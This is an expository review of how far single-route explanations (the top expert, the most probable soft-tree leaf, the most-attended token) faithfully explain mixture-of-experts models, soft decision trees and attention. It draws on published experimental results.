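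Temperature directly controls how concentrated the weights are. In the usual convention, the model divides the scores by a temperature $T$ before the softmax, so a higher temperature flattens the weights. At $T = 2$, for example, the earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0 give a top weight of 0.51 instead of 0.67. Some papers multiply by the temperature instead, so a higher value sharpens the weights. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* multiplies each similarity score by a "temperature" that starts at 10 and changes in training. For two experts with similarities of 0.5 and 0.4, multiplying by 10 changes the split from 0.52 and 0.48 to 0.73 and 0.27. Temperature alone can't change the order of the scores in either convention, so the top-route explanation stays the same even when the remaining weight changes a lot.

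Annealing means changing the temperature during training, usually from high to low. At first every expert gets enough weight to learn, and later most of the weight goes to one. Only the temperature used at prediction time matters for an explanation. If a model blends its experts throughout training and then uses only the top route, it may lose accuracy, because the experts learned to work as a sum.

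An entropy penalty increases the loss when an input's weight is spread across several routes. In the example with outputs of +1 and −1 and a correct answer of 0.2, the blended loss is lowest with a weight of 0.6 on the better expert. Adding half the entropy to the loss moves the best weight only to about 0.63. Adding the full entropy makes the best weight 1, but training that starts from an even split and moves in small steps would get stuck at about 0.71. Reversing the sign of the penalty flattens the weights.

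Single-expert routing uses one expert's output instead of a blend. *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) studies a version that runs only the highest-scoring expert and adds random noise to the scores during training so that other experts are sometimes chosen. The model multiplies the chosen expert's output by that expert's softmax weight among all the experts. If the weight were always 1, a small change in the scores wouldn't affect the output, so the prediction error couldn't train the router. A weight of 0.3 makes the chosen expert's output smaller, but no other expert contributes the remaining 0.7.

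### Load balancing

*Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (Ismail, Arik and colleagues, 2022) describes how competition can go too far, with the gate favouring a few experts, which then train faster and get chosen even more. Nowlan and Hinton welcomed something similar, since dropping surplus experts helped explain why their mixtures did well on new speakers. In a large language model, however, unused experts waste memory, so developers add a load-balancing loss that spreads inputs more evenly across the experts.

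Shazeer and colleagues' version penalises differences in the total weight that experts receive. *Cosine-Similarity Routing* penalises any expert whose average routing probability falls below 0.05% or rises above 0.40%. An equal share for each of its 256 experts would be 0.39%. The share of unused experts fell from 30–32% in earlier configurations to between 0 and 6%, although some configurations also differed in the number or size of their experts. The models began with one expert per token and later switched to four, because starting with several often left many experts permanently unused, although starting with two and moving to four left none unused.

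The penalty from Ismail and colleagues is looser. It adds a term $e^{-kU_i}$ for each expert, where $U_i$ is the expert's average weight and $k$ is a constant. With $k = 10$, an expert with no weight adds 1 to the penalty, one with a tenth of the weight adds 0.37, and one with half adds less than 0.01. An even split still has the lowest total, but the pressure towards it is weak once every expert has some weight.

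All three losses use averages over many inputs, so they don't measure how concentrated the weights are for any one input. A perfectly balanced layer may therefore use one route for each input or blend several. Balancing can still change the top expert for a token whose highest scores are close, and it affects what the experts learn.

### When training data can reveal the individual experts

People who name an expert often take it to represent something beyond the model, such as a type of customer or a grammatical category. Accurate predictions are weak evidence for that, because different expert outputs can produce the same weighted sum. At equal weights, for example, outputs of +5 and −5 give the same sum as +1 and −1.

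Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparse Routing Help*, analyse a more favourable case. They assume that a known number of experts, $k$, really did generate the data, each adding the same known amount of noise to its prediction. The separation $\Delta$ is the average difference between the two most similar experts. With $n$ observations, the best-fitting mixture approaches the true overall distribution at a rate of $\sqrt{\log n / n}$, however small the separation. For the individual experts the error bound is larger, growing as

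$$\Delta^{-(2k-2)} \sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}.$$

Halving the separation makes this bound 4 times larger with two experts and 16,384 times larger with eight. If the eight experts form four well-separated pairs, the factor is again 4, because it depends only on the size of the largest cluster.

Sparse routing helps in a similar way. When only $K$ experts are active for each input, the exponent depends on $K$ instead of $k$, at least in regions of the input space common enough to supply data. With one active expert, the formula no longer includes the separation. But this last result covers only the function in use at each input, and doesn't guarantee that every expert is fully recovered. The formulas are upper bounds, so the true errors may be smaller.

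Ordinary training may not find the best fit either. Chen and colleagues built a task with four clusters of data that a mixture of linear experts could solve perfectly. Training nonlinear experts recovered the clusters, but training linear experts did not. The random starting weights determined which expert handled which cluster, so "expert 3" may handle a different cluster in a second training run.

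Anyone who runs a trained model can still check which expert had the most weight, but the results limit what we can infer from that expert about the process behind the data. They also don't carry over directly to language models like Mixtral, which add expert outputs together, whereas in Nguyen and colleagues' setting each observation comes from one expert.

### Designs that use one route, and a design that uses them all

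Ismail and colleagues built a model whose top-route explanation is exact, because only the most probable expert runs at prediction time. Its experts are simple enough to read, such as linear formulas or small soft trees. They trained it with the third 1991 loss plus several extra terms. The table below gives the average error in predicting sales for a chain of shops, with 20 experts in each mixture.

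| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| One linear formula | 1,499 |
| One soft tree | 1,181 |
| Linear gate, linear experts | 1,299 |
| Linear gate, soft-tree experts | 821 |
| Neural-network gate, soft-tree experts | 548 |
| Ordinary neural network | 458 |

The fully readable versions were much less accurate here. A neural-network gate recovers most of the lost accuracy, but then the reason for choosing an expert is hard to read, even though the choice is exact. Sending about 57% of the inputs to an ordinary neural network, with an interpretable expert handling the other 43%, lowered the error to 452. On other tasks, the readable models lost little or no accuracy. For credit scores, the readable model's error was 3.37, against 3.32 for neural networks, and it often beat them at forecasting time series. These comparisons are between whole designs, so they don't measure what a given mixture loses by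 dropping its lower-weighted experts.

In one study, 15 participants correctly predicted how the sales model would respond to a changed input 69% of the time. With a standard method for explaining an ordinary neural network, they were correct 42% of the time. The two sets of explanations described different models, so some of the gap may be because the simpler model was easier to predict.

Knowing the exact route can also reveal little. Ismail and colleagues present a two-expert model of electricity use as an if/else rule. If the last three readings are all 1, one expert predicts 0.831 and the other 0.819, so the choice of expert barely changes the prediction.

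*FEAMOE* (Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, 2022) trains with the same 1991 loss but outputs the weighted sum, and its explanations include every expert rather than only the top one. It computes each expert's Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features, and averages them across experts using the gate weights. This treats the gate as fixed. Suppose one expert always outputs 0, another always outputs 1, and a single feature determines which of them gets the weight. Each expert's Shapley values are all zero, so their average is zero too, even though that feature decides the answer.

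*From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues, 2023) introduces Soft MoE, a design developed for images. Each expert has one or more input slots, and each slot holds a weighted average of all the tokens in the image. The experts process the slots, and each token's output is a weighted average of all the results. This leaves no token unprocessed and no expert unused, so the model needs no load-balancing loss. As the model's vectors get longer, softmax puts nearly all the weight on one item, so Puigcerver and colleagues rescale the vectors to keep training stable.

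The blending doesn't seem to hurt accuracy. With a similar training budget, a Soft MoE model scored 88.5% on the ImageNet image-recognition test, against 88.6% for a standard transformer that took more than five times as long per image. But the blending makes "expert 5 processed this token" a poor explanation. Suppose 80% of the weight behind a token's output comes from one of expert 5's slots, and the token had 10% of the weight in that slot's input. Naming expert 5 then leaves out 20% of the weight behind the output, and other tokens had 90% of the weight in the slot's input.

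## Soft decision trees and their most probable path

A soft decision tree is probably the easiest mixture to explain by one route, because each route is a short list of decisions ending in a fixed answer. Frosst and Hinton chose the design for this reason. They thought explaining a neural network through its hidden layers was hopeless, so they trained a tree to imitate the network and proposed using the tree instead.

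### How Frosst and Hinton's tree works

Each fork $i$ has a filter $w_i$, which holds one weight for every input, and a bias $b_i$. The share of the input that goes right is

$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(x \cdot w_i + b_i)\big).$$

For an image, the filter has a weight for each pixel, and the score in brackets is high when bright pixels fall where the weights are positive. Frosst and Hinton added $\beta$, the inverse temperature, to avoid very soft decisions. With a score of 0.4, the probability of taking the right branch is 60% when $\beta$ is 1, 88% when it is 5 and 98% when it is 10. As before, $P^\ell(x)$ is a leaf's path probability and $Q^\ell$ is its fixed distribution over the classes. Frosst and Hinton call each leaf a "bigot" because its distribution is the same for every input.

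The model answers with its most probable leaf alone, so the path to that leaf shows exactly where the answer came from. Frosst and Hinton describe the test accuracy from averaging all the leaves as "marginally better", but give no figure for the difference. Cinquin, Rukat and colleagues (2023) say more strongly, in *Variational Boosted Soft Trees*, that the single path performs worse than averaging.

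The training loss in their paper contains a mistake. With $T_k$ for the target probability of class $k$, it reads

$$L(x) = -\log\Big(\sum_\ell P^\ell(x) \sum_k T_k \log Q^\ell_k\Big).$$

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the large bracket is normally negative and its logarithm isn't a real number. Their text describes something sensible, the cross-entropy between each leaf and the target, weighted by path probability:

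$$L(x) = -\sum_\ell P^\ell(x) \sum_k T_k \log Q^\ell_k.$$

Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022), in *POETREE*, use this version to train soft trees that model doctors' decisions. Like the competitive losses of 1991, it penalizes each route separately, so a confident mistake can add a lot to the loss even at low weight. Suppose one leaf has 90% of the weight and gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, while another has 10% and gives it 0.001. The loss is 0.70, nearly all of it from the second leaf. The cross-entropy of the averaged prediction would be only 0.12. The loss therefore falls sharply if training moves weight off the second leaf or makes it less confident. In practice the choice of loss may not matter much. Pace and colleagues compared this loss with one based on the averaged prediction and one based on the most probable leaf alone, and accuracy was 0.78, 0.76 and 0.77 respectively,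 each with a standard error of 0.01.

Frosst and Hinton also had to stop forks from getting stuck. Without a penalty, some forks sent almost everything to one side, where the sigmoid is nearly flat and training can barely change it. Let $\alpha_i$ be the average share that fork $i$ sends right, counting each input by how much of it reaches the fork. The penalty is

$$C = -\lambda \sum_i 2^{-d_i}\big(\tfrac{1}{2}\log \alpha_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\alpha_i)\big),$$

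where $d_i$ is the fork's depth and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. Ignoring the factor for depth, an even split costs 0.69 and a split of 90 to 10 costs 1.20. The penalty halves at each level because a fork near the bottom may separate only two classes, one much more common than the other. Like the load-balancing losses, it doesn't limit how sharply a fork splits any one input. Pace and colleagues found that it made runs more consistent but barely affected accuracy.

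On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a tree with eight levels reached at most 94.45% accuracy when trained on the correct labels, while a convolutional neural network reached 99.21%. Frosst and Hinton then trained the tree on a blend of the correct labels and the network's predicted probabilities, a technique called distillation, and its accuracy rose to 96.76%. Distillation also raised accuracy at predicting the outcome of Connect Four games from 78.63% to 80.60%. On a dataset of letters described by numerical attributes, it raised accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, still far below the 95.9% of the networks that the tree was trained to imitate.

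A path through the distilled tree explains the tree's prediction, not the network's. Given their accuracies on MNIST, the two must disagree on at least 2.45% of test images. Even when they agree, the tree reaches the answer in a completely different way, as Frosst and Hinton say.

### Three readings of one tree

An earlier example had a tree whose heaviest leaf was on the lighter side of the first fork. Here is the same tree with an answer at each leaf.

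| Path | Path probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Left (0.4), then left (0.9) | 0.36 | A |
| Left (0.4), then right (0.1) | 0.04 | A |
| Right (0.6), then left (0.5) | 0.30 | B |
| Right (0.6), then right (0.5) | 0.30 | B |

The most probable leaf predicts A, so a model using Frosst and Hinton's rule predicts A. The greedy path, which takes the more probable branch at every fork, goes right at the root and reaches B however the tie below it is broken. The whole mixture also predicts B, with a probability of 0.60.

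*A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) describes greedy inference as needing the least computation but being "prone to local optima". The example shows this problem if we change the weights of the right-hand leaves to 0.33 and 0.27 and have the lighter one predict A. The greedy path still ends at B, but the most probable leaf predicts A, and the mixture gives A a probability of 0.67. So neither shortcut is always closer to the mixture.

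Sharper forks bring the three readings into agreement. Temperature can't change which route ranks first in a single softmax, but it can in a tree, because a leaf's weight is a product of several shares. Doubling $\beta$ in the original example changes the root's split to 0.69 and 0.31. The previous top leaf now has weight 0.30 and each leaf on the right has 0.35, so all three readings give B. As $\beta$ grows further, nearly all the weight moves to the greedy path unless one of its forks is exactly tied.

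The two rules also require different information to check. A greedy path depends only on the forks along it, which is eight of the 255 in the MNIST tree. Confirming that a leaf is the most probable can require looking at other forks. In the table, the leaf with 0.36 is the most probable only because the right-hand fork splits evenly. If that fork split 0.7 to 0.3, one of the B leaves would have 0.42 and the model's answer would change, even though the fork isn't on the path to the 0.36 leaf. Frosst and Hinton's explanation lists the filters on the path and the branch taken at each, so it describes exactly how to reach the chosen leaf but may not explain why that leaf was the most probable. This problem doesn't arise when the path probability is above one half, because no other leaf can match it.

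POETREE combines two of the rules to predict actions, such as whether a doctor will order a brain scan for a patient who may have Alzheimer's disease. It takes the predicted action from the most probable leaf and the confidence in that action from the whole mixture. For the tree in the table, it would recommend A with 40% confidence. Pace and colleagues also suggest measuring how widely the weight is spread over the leaves separately from how uncertain the leaves' predictions are. Either figure would be useful to report alongside a path.

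### Trees in which the readings agree

Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020) measured the agreement directly in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*. Their model, ProtoTree, first uses a convolutional network to turn a photograph into a grid of vectors, one per patch. Each fork has a prototype, a vector that corresponds to a patch of a training image, such as one showing a red chest. The share of the input that goes to the right branch is $e^{-\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the prototype and the most similar patch in the photograph. The results below are for trees that recognise 200 species of birds.

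| Rule | Accuracy | Fidelity to the full mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all leaves | 82.20% | |
| Most probable leaf | 82.19% | 0.999 |
| Greedy path | 82.07% | 0.987 |

Using the most probable leaf changed the predicted label of about 1 image in 1,000, and using the greedy path changed about 13 in 1,000. The greedy path lowered accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points, so most of its label changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another or cancelled out in their effect on accuracy.

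Agreement is so high because, after training, most leaves either gave nearly all their probability to one species or were almost uniform. A uniform leaf adds the same amount to every species' probability and can't affect which comes first, so Nauta and colleagues pruned those leaves with almost no loss of accuracy. That left about 202 forks, and so about 203 leaves for the 200 species. If each species had exactly one leaf, and that leaf gave all its probability to that species, a species' probability in the mixture would equal the path probability of its leaf. The most probable leaf would then always give the mixture's answer, even if its path probability were only 0.1.

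ProtoTree comes close to that arrangement, so its fidelity is good evidence that one leaf gives the right label but weak evidence that this leaf had most of the weight.

*ResOT* (2020), which classifies neural signals, also found no loss of performance from following a greedy path, because its forks sent samples left or right with very low uncertainty and so gave the other paths little weight. The low weight of the other paths is a better basis for a top-route explanation than ProtoTree's matching labels, because the explanation then leaves out little of the computation.

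*Adaptive Neural Trees* (2018) describes trees that can transform and route their inputs with small neural networks. Across its models, using a single path instead of all paths changed the error by at most 0.06 percentage points in classification and 0.158 in mean squared error in regression, where the output is a number. Regression is the stricter test because any weight on a leaf with a different number shifts the average, whereas a class label changes only when another class becomes more probable.

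### The cost of hardening a control policy

Hardening turns a trained soft tree into an ordinary tree that sends each input down one path. The results so far suggest that this barely reduces performance, but it can severely damage the performance of control policies. These are models that choose actions, usually trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts them by trial and error to earn more reward.

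*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2019) trained soft trees on several tasks and then hardened them. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) repeated the procedure and also trained hard trees from the start. The table gives average rewards, where higher is better. In Cart Pole, the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, and the maximum reward is 500.

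| Task and study | Soft tree | Same tree, hardened | Hard tree trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, Silva and colleagues | 500 | 499.5 | |
| Lunar Lander, Silva and colleagues | 97.9 | −88 | |
| Cart Pole, Marton and colleagues | 500 | 128 | 500 |
| Lunar Lander, Marton and colleagues | −124 | −221 | −57 |
| Acrobot, Marton and colleagues | −77 | −205 | −80 |
| Pendulum, Marton and colleagues | −310 | −1,343 | −323 |

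Hardening lowered the Cart Pole reward by half a point in one study and by 372 points in the other, so the loss depends on the particular tree as well as the task. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) cites Silva and colleagues as showing that trees can be hardened without sacrificing quality. This is true of their Cart Pole result, but hardening lowered their Lunar Lander policy's reward from 97.9 to −88.

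These losses shouldn't all be attributed to following a single path, because the conversion also simplifies the forks and leaves. Each fork keeps only the input feature with the largest weight, and each leaf keeps only its most probable action.

Pace and colleagues' results let us roughly separate the effect of hard forks from that of dropping inputs. Reducing each fork to a hard test of one input lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 74.7% for brain scans, and from 79.9% to 75.9% for antibiotic prescriptions in intensive care. Another version adjusted each fork's threshold using the true values of the other inputs. Algebraically, this restores the full filter, so the only remaining change is the switch to hard forks. Its accuracy was 76.9% for brain scans and 77.8% for prescriptions. On this reading, hard forks lowered accuracy by 0.7 and 2.1 points, and dropping inputs lowered it by another 2.2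 and 1.9. The standard errors are as large as one point, so the exact split is uncertain, but neither change accounts for the whole loss.

Pace and colleagues' trees lost much less than the control policies, perhaps because they only predict decisions that doctors have already made. A control policy's action affects its next input, so errors can build up. If a hardened tree had an independent 1% chance of deviating from the soft tree's action at each step, it would have less than a 1% chance of completing 500 steps without a deviation. Many deviations are harmless, but a fidelity of 0.99 could still be inadequate for balancing a pole, even if it would be excellent for labelling birds.

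The last column of the table suggests that hard forks are not the main problem. Marton and colleagues' method, SYMPOL, rounds the share at each fork to 0 or 1 throughout training, so the tree that earns the reward in training is the same one people read afterwards. Because rounding has no useful slope, the method ignores the rounding step when it works out how to adjust the parameters. The resulting tree did about as well as the soft tree on three of the four tasks and better on Lunar Lander, although an ordinary neural network scored 241 there. On Pendulum, it nearly matched the soft tree, even though a soft tree can blend its leaves into intermediate amounts of force. A lack of intermediate values therefore can't explain most of the fall to −1,343.

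Two other papers support this conclusion. *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (2024) trains hard trees whose forks still use many inputs. Its tree for Lunar Lander had 32 leaves, while VIPER, which trains trees to imitate a neural network, needed more than 1,300 leaves to perform nearly as well. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also improves hard trees directly, and its results are competitive with VIPER's. In 4 of its 17 environments, one of the tree methods beat the neural networks.

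Silva and colleagues asked 15 participants to work out what Cart Pole policies would do. The participants were faster with a hardened tree than with a simplified neural network, and rated the tree as more usable. But a hardened tree can be easy to read because the conversion removed what it needed to perform well. After pruning, Marton and colleagues' hardened trees averaged 16.5 nodes, against 50.5 for the trees they trained directly, and the hardened trees performed much worse.

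*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) extends the direct method to groups of trees, with weights that vary from input to input. Each tree still has one exact path, but the prediction is a weighted mixture of the trees' outputs. Naming one tree's path therefore leaves out the other trees' contributions, just as naming a soft tree's most probable path leaves out those of its other paths.

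### What an exact path leaves out

Even when a model answers with one leaf and an explanation lists the correct path to it, the list can hide how close the decisions were. The entry is "went right" whether the share was 0.51 or 0.99, although a tiny change to the input could reverse the first decision. The path to the most probable leaf can even take the less likely branch at a fork. In the earlier table, it goes left at the root, where 60% of the input went right. Printing the share at each fork would fix most of this, and so would giving the probability and answer of the second most probable leaf.

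The filters are harder to interpret, because an MNIST image has 784 pixels and an eight-fork path therefore involves 6,272 weights. Frosst and Hinton display the filters as pictures, some of which are easy to understand. One fork in a smaller tree separates 3s from 8s using the strokes that would close the open side of a 3. In the Connect Four tree, the first filter separates games played near the edges of the board from those played in the centre. Pictures help less when the inputs are a table of unrelated measurements. Even a clear picture doesn't show why a particular image took the right-hand branch, because a fork adds up each pixel's brightness multiplied by its weight, and two images can reach the same total through different pixels.

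Yang's 2026 method is designed to make the forks readable without hardening them. It converts the absolute weights at each fork into shares that add up to one, and training rewards shares that are far from equal. On small images of digits, it cut the effective number of inputs per fork from 45.28 to 9.06 and raised accuracy from 92.3% to 94.6%. A standard penalty on large weights gave a higher accuracy of 96.0% but left the effective number at 43.25. On the wine data described earlier, Yang's method lowered accuracy from 100% to 93.9%, about two extra mistakes on a test set of 36 wines.

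Yang also tried the method on control tasks. In a simple version of Pac-Man, the effective number of inputs fell from 9.46 to 1.96, and the policy still cleared the map in every evaluation of the reported run. Each task had only two runs, so the result is promising but preliminary.

Yang argues that these structural measurements don't need a study with human readers. That is reasonable for a claim about how many inputs a fork uses, but a claim that people understand the trees better does need one. Yang also points out that the weights depend on how researchers scale the inputs. A large weight on an input that hardly varies has little effect on the fork's decision. Clearer forks make each path easier to read, but no single path fully explains the prediction, because Yang's tree blends the scores of all its leaves.

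ProtoTree replaces the filters with image patches, and an average path contains about eight of them. The patches can reveal bad reasons for a prediction as well as good ones. One fork separated grey catbirds from black terns partly by checking for a green leaf, because the terns in the training photographs usually had sky or water behind them. But Nauta and colleagues say it isn't always clear why the model finds a patch similar to a prototype. A reader may assume a white chest caused the match when the model was responding to a texture.

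This difficulty is greater when the forks work on features computed by a large network. Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *CDT*, describe one such design, Neural-Backed Decision Trees, which replaces the last layer of an image network with a tree and keeps the convolutional layers before it. They think relying so heavily on a deep network severely hinders interpretability. A path through such a tree can be perfectly accurate about the final decisions but leave out how the network computed the features those decisions use.

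Some faults are visible only in the whole tree. Marton and colleagues trained a hard tree to cross a small grid world and reach a goal without stepping into lava, and it succeeded every time. When they read the tree, they saw that it had learned to follow the wall and avoid lava, but not to look for the goal, which was always in the same corner. They moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck, as they expected from reading the tree. Training with random positions fixed the problem. Any single path through the first tree would have looked like a sensible reason for a step, because the fault was that no path included a test for the goal.

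## Attention weights and the most-attended token

Unlike the top leaf of a soft tree, which holds a fixed answer, the most-attended token identifies only a position in the text, because the routes of an attention head are vectors that change with every input. People often go further and treat the word at that position as the reason for the output. Researchers began testing this interpretation directly in 2019, and most of their results are evidence against it, although the models they tested were much simpler than current language models.

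### How an attention head computes its output

Suppose an attention head is updating the token "was" in "the cat that chased dogs was", and we consider only three of the tokens it can attend to. The head multiplies the hidden state of "was" by a learned matrix to get a query, and each attended token's hidden state by two other matrices to get that token's key and value. If the keys have 64 dimensions and the query's dot products with the keys of "cat", "dogs" and "the" are 24, 12 and 0, dividing by the square root of 64 gives scores of 3, 1.5 and 0. Softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04.

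The head then multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results. For simplicity, suppose the values have two dimensions: (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 4) for "dogs" and (0, 0) for "the". The sum is about (0.79, 0.70). A final matrix converts this sum to the size of the hidden state, and the model adds the result to the hidden state of "was".

"Cat" has more than four times the weight of "dogs", but their contribution vectors are almost the same length. This can happen because the keys determine how much weight a token gets, while the values determine what information the head moves from it, and the model learns the key and value matrices separately. The weights do show that the head attended mostly to "cat", but saying that the next word was "tired" because of "cat" assumes much more, including that the hidden state at that position still mainly represents the word "cat".

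### Different weights, same prediction

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied models that classify texts, answer questions about them or judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and keeps a running summary called the hidden state. The hidden state at each word could therefore hold information from the whole text. A single attention step took a weighted average of the hidden states, and a small final layer turned the resulting vector into an answer. This setting should suit a top-route explanation, since there is only one mixture and it comes just before the answer.

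If the attention weights explain the answer, they should roughly agree with other measures of each word's importance. Jain and Wallace compared them with two such measures, the gradient (how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word) and the change in the output when the word is deleted. They measured how well the rankings agreed with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For film reviews, attention had an average correlation of 0.37 with the gradients and about 0.30 with deletion. For telling hockey posts from baseball posts, the averages were between 0.05 and 0.14. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, the correlation with the gradients rose to about 0.65 on both tasks.

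Jain and Wallace acknowledge that in Kendall's tau a disagreement about two filler words counts as much as one about two important words, so filler words in a long text can lower the score. But the same noise affected the comparison between the gradient and deletion rankings, which generally agreed with each other better than with attention.

In the best-known experiments, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights of a trained model and left the hidden states alone. In one, they shuffled the weights among the words of each text 100 times. In the other, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by a total variation distance of at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. In their example, a negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste" and gave an output of 0.01, where 0 means negative. When they moved the attention to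 "was", the output was still 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006.

Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either is misleading. A milder reading is that the choice of weights made little difference. If nearly every hidden state in the review favours "negative", almost any set of weights will give "negative", just as weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give A when all three routes answer A. The experiment is good evidence that the prediction didn't depend on which word had the most weight, but it doesn't show that the original weights misdescribe the sum, because the model used those weights to compute it.

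The weights mattered more in one task, detecting diabetes from hospital notes. For patients the model classed as diabetic, changing the weights often changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these notes are very strong evidence of the diagnosis, so the prediction changes when the model stops attending to them.

### Removing the most-attended item

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed weights instead of moving them. Their main model blends words into sentence vectors, then blends those into one document vector. They tested the second step, which typically covers ten or fewer sentences. For each document, they set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted category changed. They then did the same with the weight of a randomly chosen sentence.

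In 7.6% to 12.2% of cases on four datasets of reviews and questions, removing the most-attended sentence changed the prediction but removing the random one didn't. The reverse was rarer, so the top weight carries some information about importance. But in 84.2% to 89.6% of cases, neither removal changed the prediction. Serrano and Smith suggest that repetition is part of the reason. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

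The random sentence wasn't matched for weight, which favours attention. Serrano and Smith also plotted the difference in weight against the difference in effect. Even when the top sentence had 0.4 more weight than the random one, removing either often had nearly the same effect on the output probabilities.

They also removed items one by one, starting with the most attended, until the prediction changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared attention with a ranking by gradient, which measures how strongly the decision responds to a small change in each weight and ignores how large the weight is. In all 16 models that used context to build their hidden states, the gradient ranking beat attention on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the reverse. In some models that attended directly to words, changing the prediction meant removing a large share of the words, so an explanation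 that named only the top few would have missed most of the words that kept the prediction from changing.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, deleted the most-attended word from the input text. On average across five datasets and five kinds of model, including one built on the transformer BERT, this changed 8.4% of decisions with the attention formula common in recurrent models and 5.4% with the dot-product formula that transformers use. Choosing the word by its attention weight multiplied by its gradient raised these figures to 11.7% and 8.2%.

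These percentages are low partly because of the tasks. Even a model that Chrysostomou and Aletras modified to make its attention more faithful reached only 14.0%, which suggests that few of the decisions depend on any single word. For the rest, no one-word explanation would be adequate, whichever word attention picked.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the weak correlations convincing but objected to the experiments with altered weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, without checking whether any trained model would produce them. The average film review in the data has 179 words and the output is a single number, so, unsurprisingly, many combinations of weights give nearly the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that people offer attention as an explanation, not the only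 one, so finding a second doesn't make the first false.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention at all by fixing all the weights to be equal and retraining. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for news articles. They dropped both news datasets from the debate because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This is a fair objection to using those datasets as evidence against attention in general, and also a good reason not to explain those particular models by their top weights.

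They trained the same model from eight random starting points. The attention weights for short film-review sentences were similar each time. The weights for notes on patients without diabetes varied a lot, so finding very different weights for those notes means less than it first appeared to.

Their main experiment trained a new LSTM to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. This worked, though the effect was smaller than when weights were chosen separately for each text. On full-length film reviews, one model trained this way scored 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, and its output probabilities differed from the original's by only 0.014 on average. The two models' attention weights differed by an average of 0.405. The maximum possible difference is about 0.69, reached when the two models put weight on entirely different words.

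Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the weights were useful outside the model that produced them. They built a classifier that processes each word separately from its neighbours, and gave it a fixed set of weights for each text. The table shows the classifier's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
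| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple classifier did better with the original LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights do pick out informative words. But this shows only that the weights are useful. It does not show that they are faithful to the LSTM, because informative words can help another classifier even if the LSTM made little use of them.

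The last row suggests why attention is a poor guide to what an LSTM used. The adversarial LSTM that supplied the weights for that row scored 0.905 on full film reviews, but the simple classifier scored only 0.700 with the same weights. The LSTM must therefore have got much of its information about the review from hidden states at words that are uninformative on their own. It had probably already copied information from the rest of the review into those hidden states.

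Tutek and Šnajder raise a different problem with the adversarial training. The new model learns to copy the original's predictions, including the wrong ones, which may push it towards similar attention. Adversaries might therefore be easier to find than Wiegreffe and Pinter's results imply. Tutek and Šnajder add that one can't tell from a large distance between two sets of weights whether the new weights are on irrelevant words or on other words that would explain the prediction equally well.

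### Searching for the most influential word

Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, measured how well attention helps someone find the word that mattered most. Their model, also an LSTM, predicts the attitude of one person or group in a sentence towards another. They masked each word in turn and defined the most influential word as the one whose masking lowered the model's confidence most. They then went through the words from most to least attended and counted how many they had to try before reaching it.

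On MPQA, a collection of annotated texts, the average was 16.98 words, and the words ranked above the influential one held 0.688 of the attention weight. Zhong and colleagues had trained this attention to match the words that human annotators marked as the reason for each label. In a survey, people found the trained attention sensible in 93.3% of cases, compared with 87.9% for attention without this training. The training made the explanations more convincing, but they were still a poor guide to what the model relied on.

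Zhong and colleagues describe the result of 0.688 as worse than random, because they expect a random ranking to give 0.5. That baseline is too low when the weight is concentrated. Suppose one word in a ten-word sentence has 0.9 of the weight, the others share the rest equally, and the influential word is equally likely to be any of the ten. The words ranked above the influential word then hold about 0.85 of the weight on average. So 0.688 may not be worse than chance, but having to try 17 words to find one is still a bad result.

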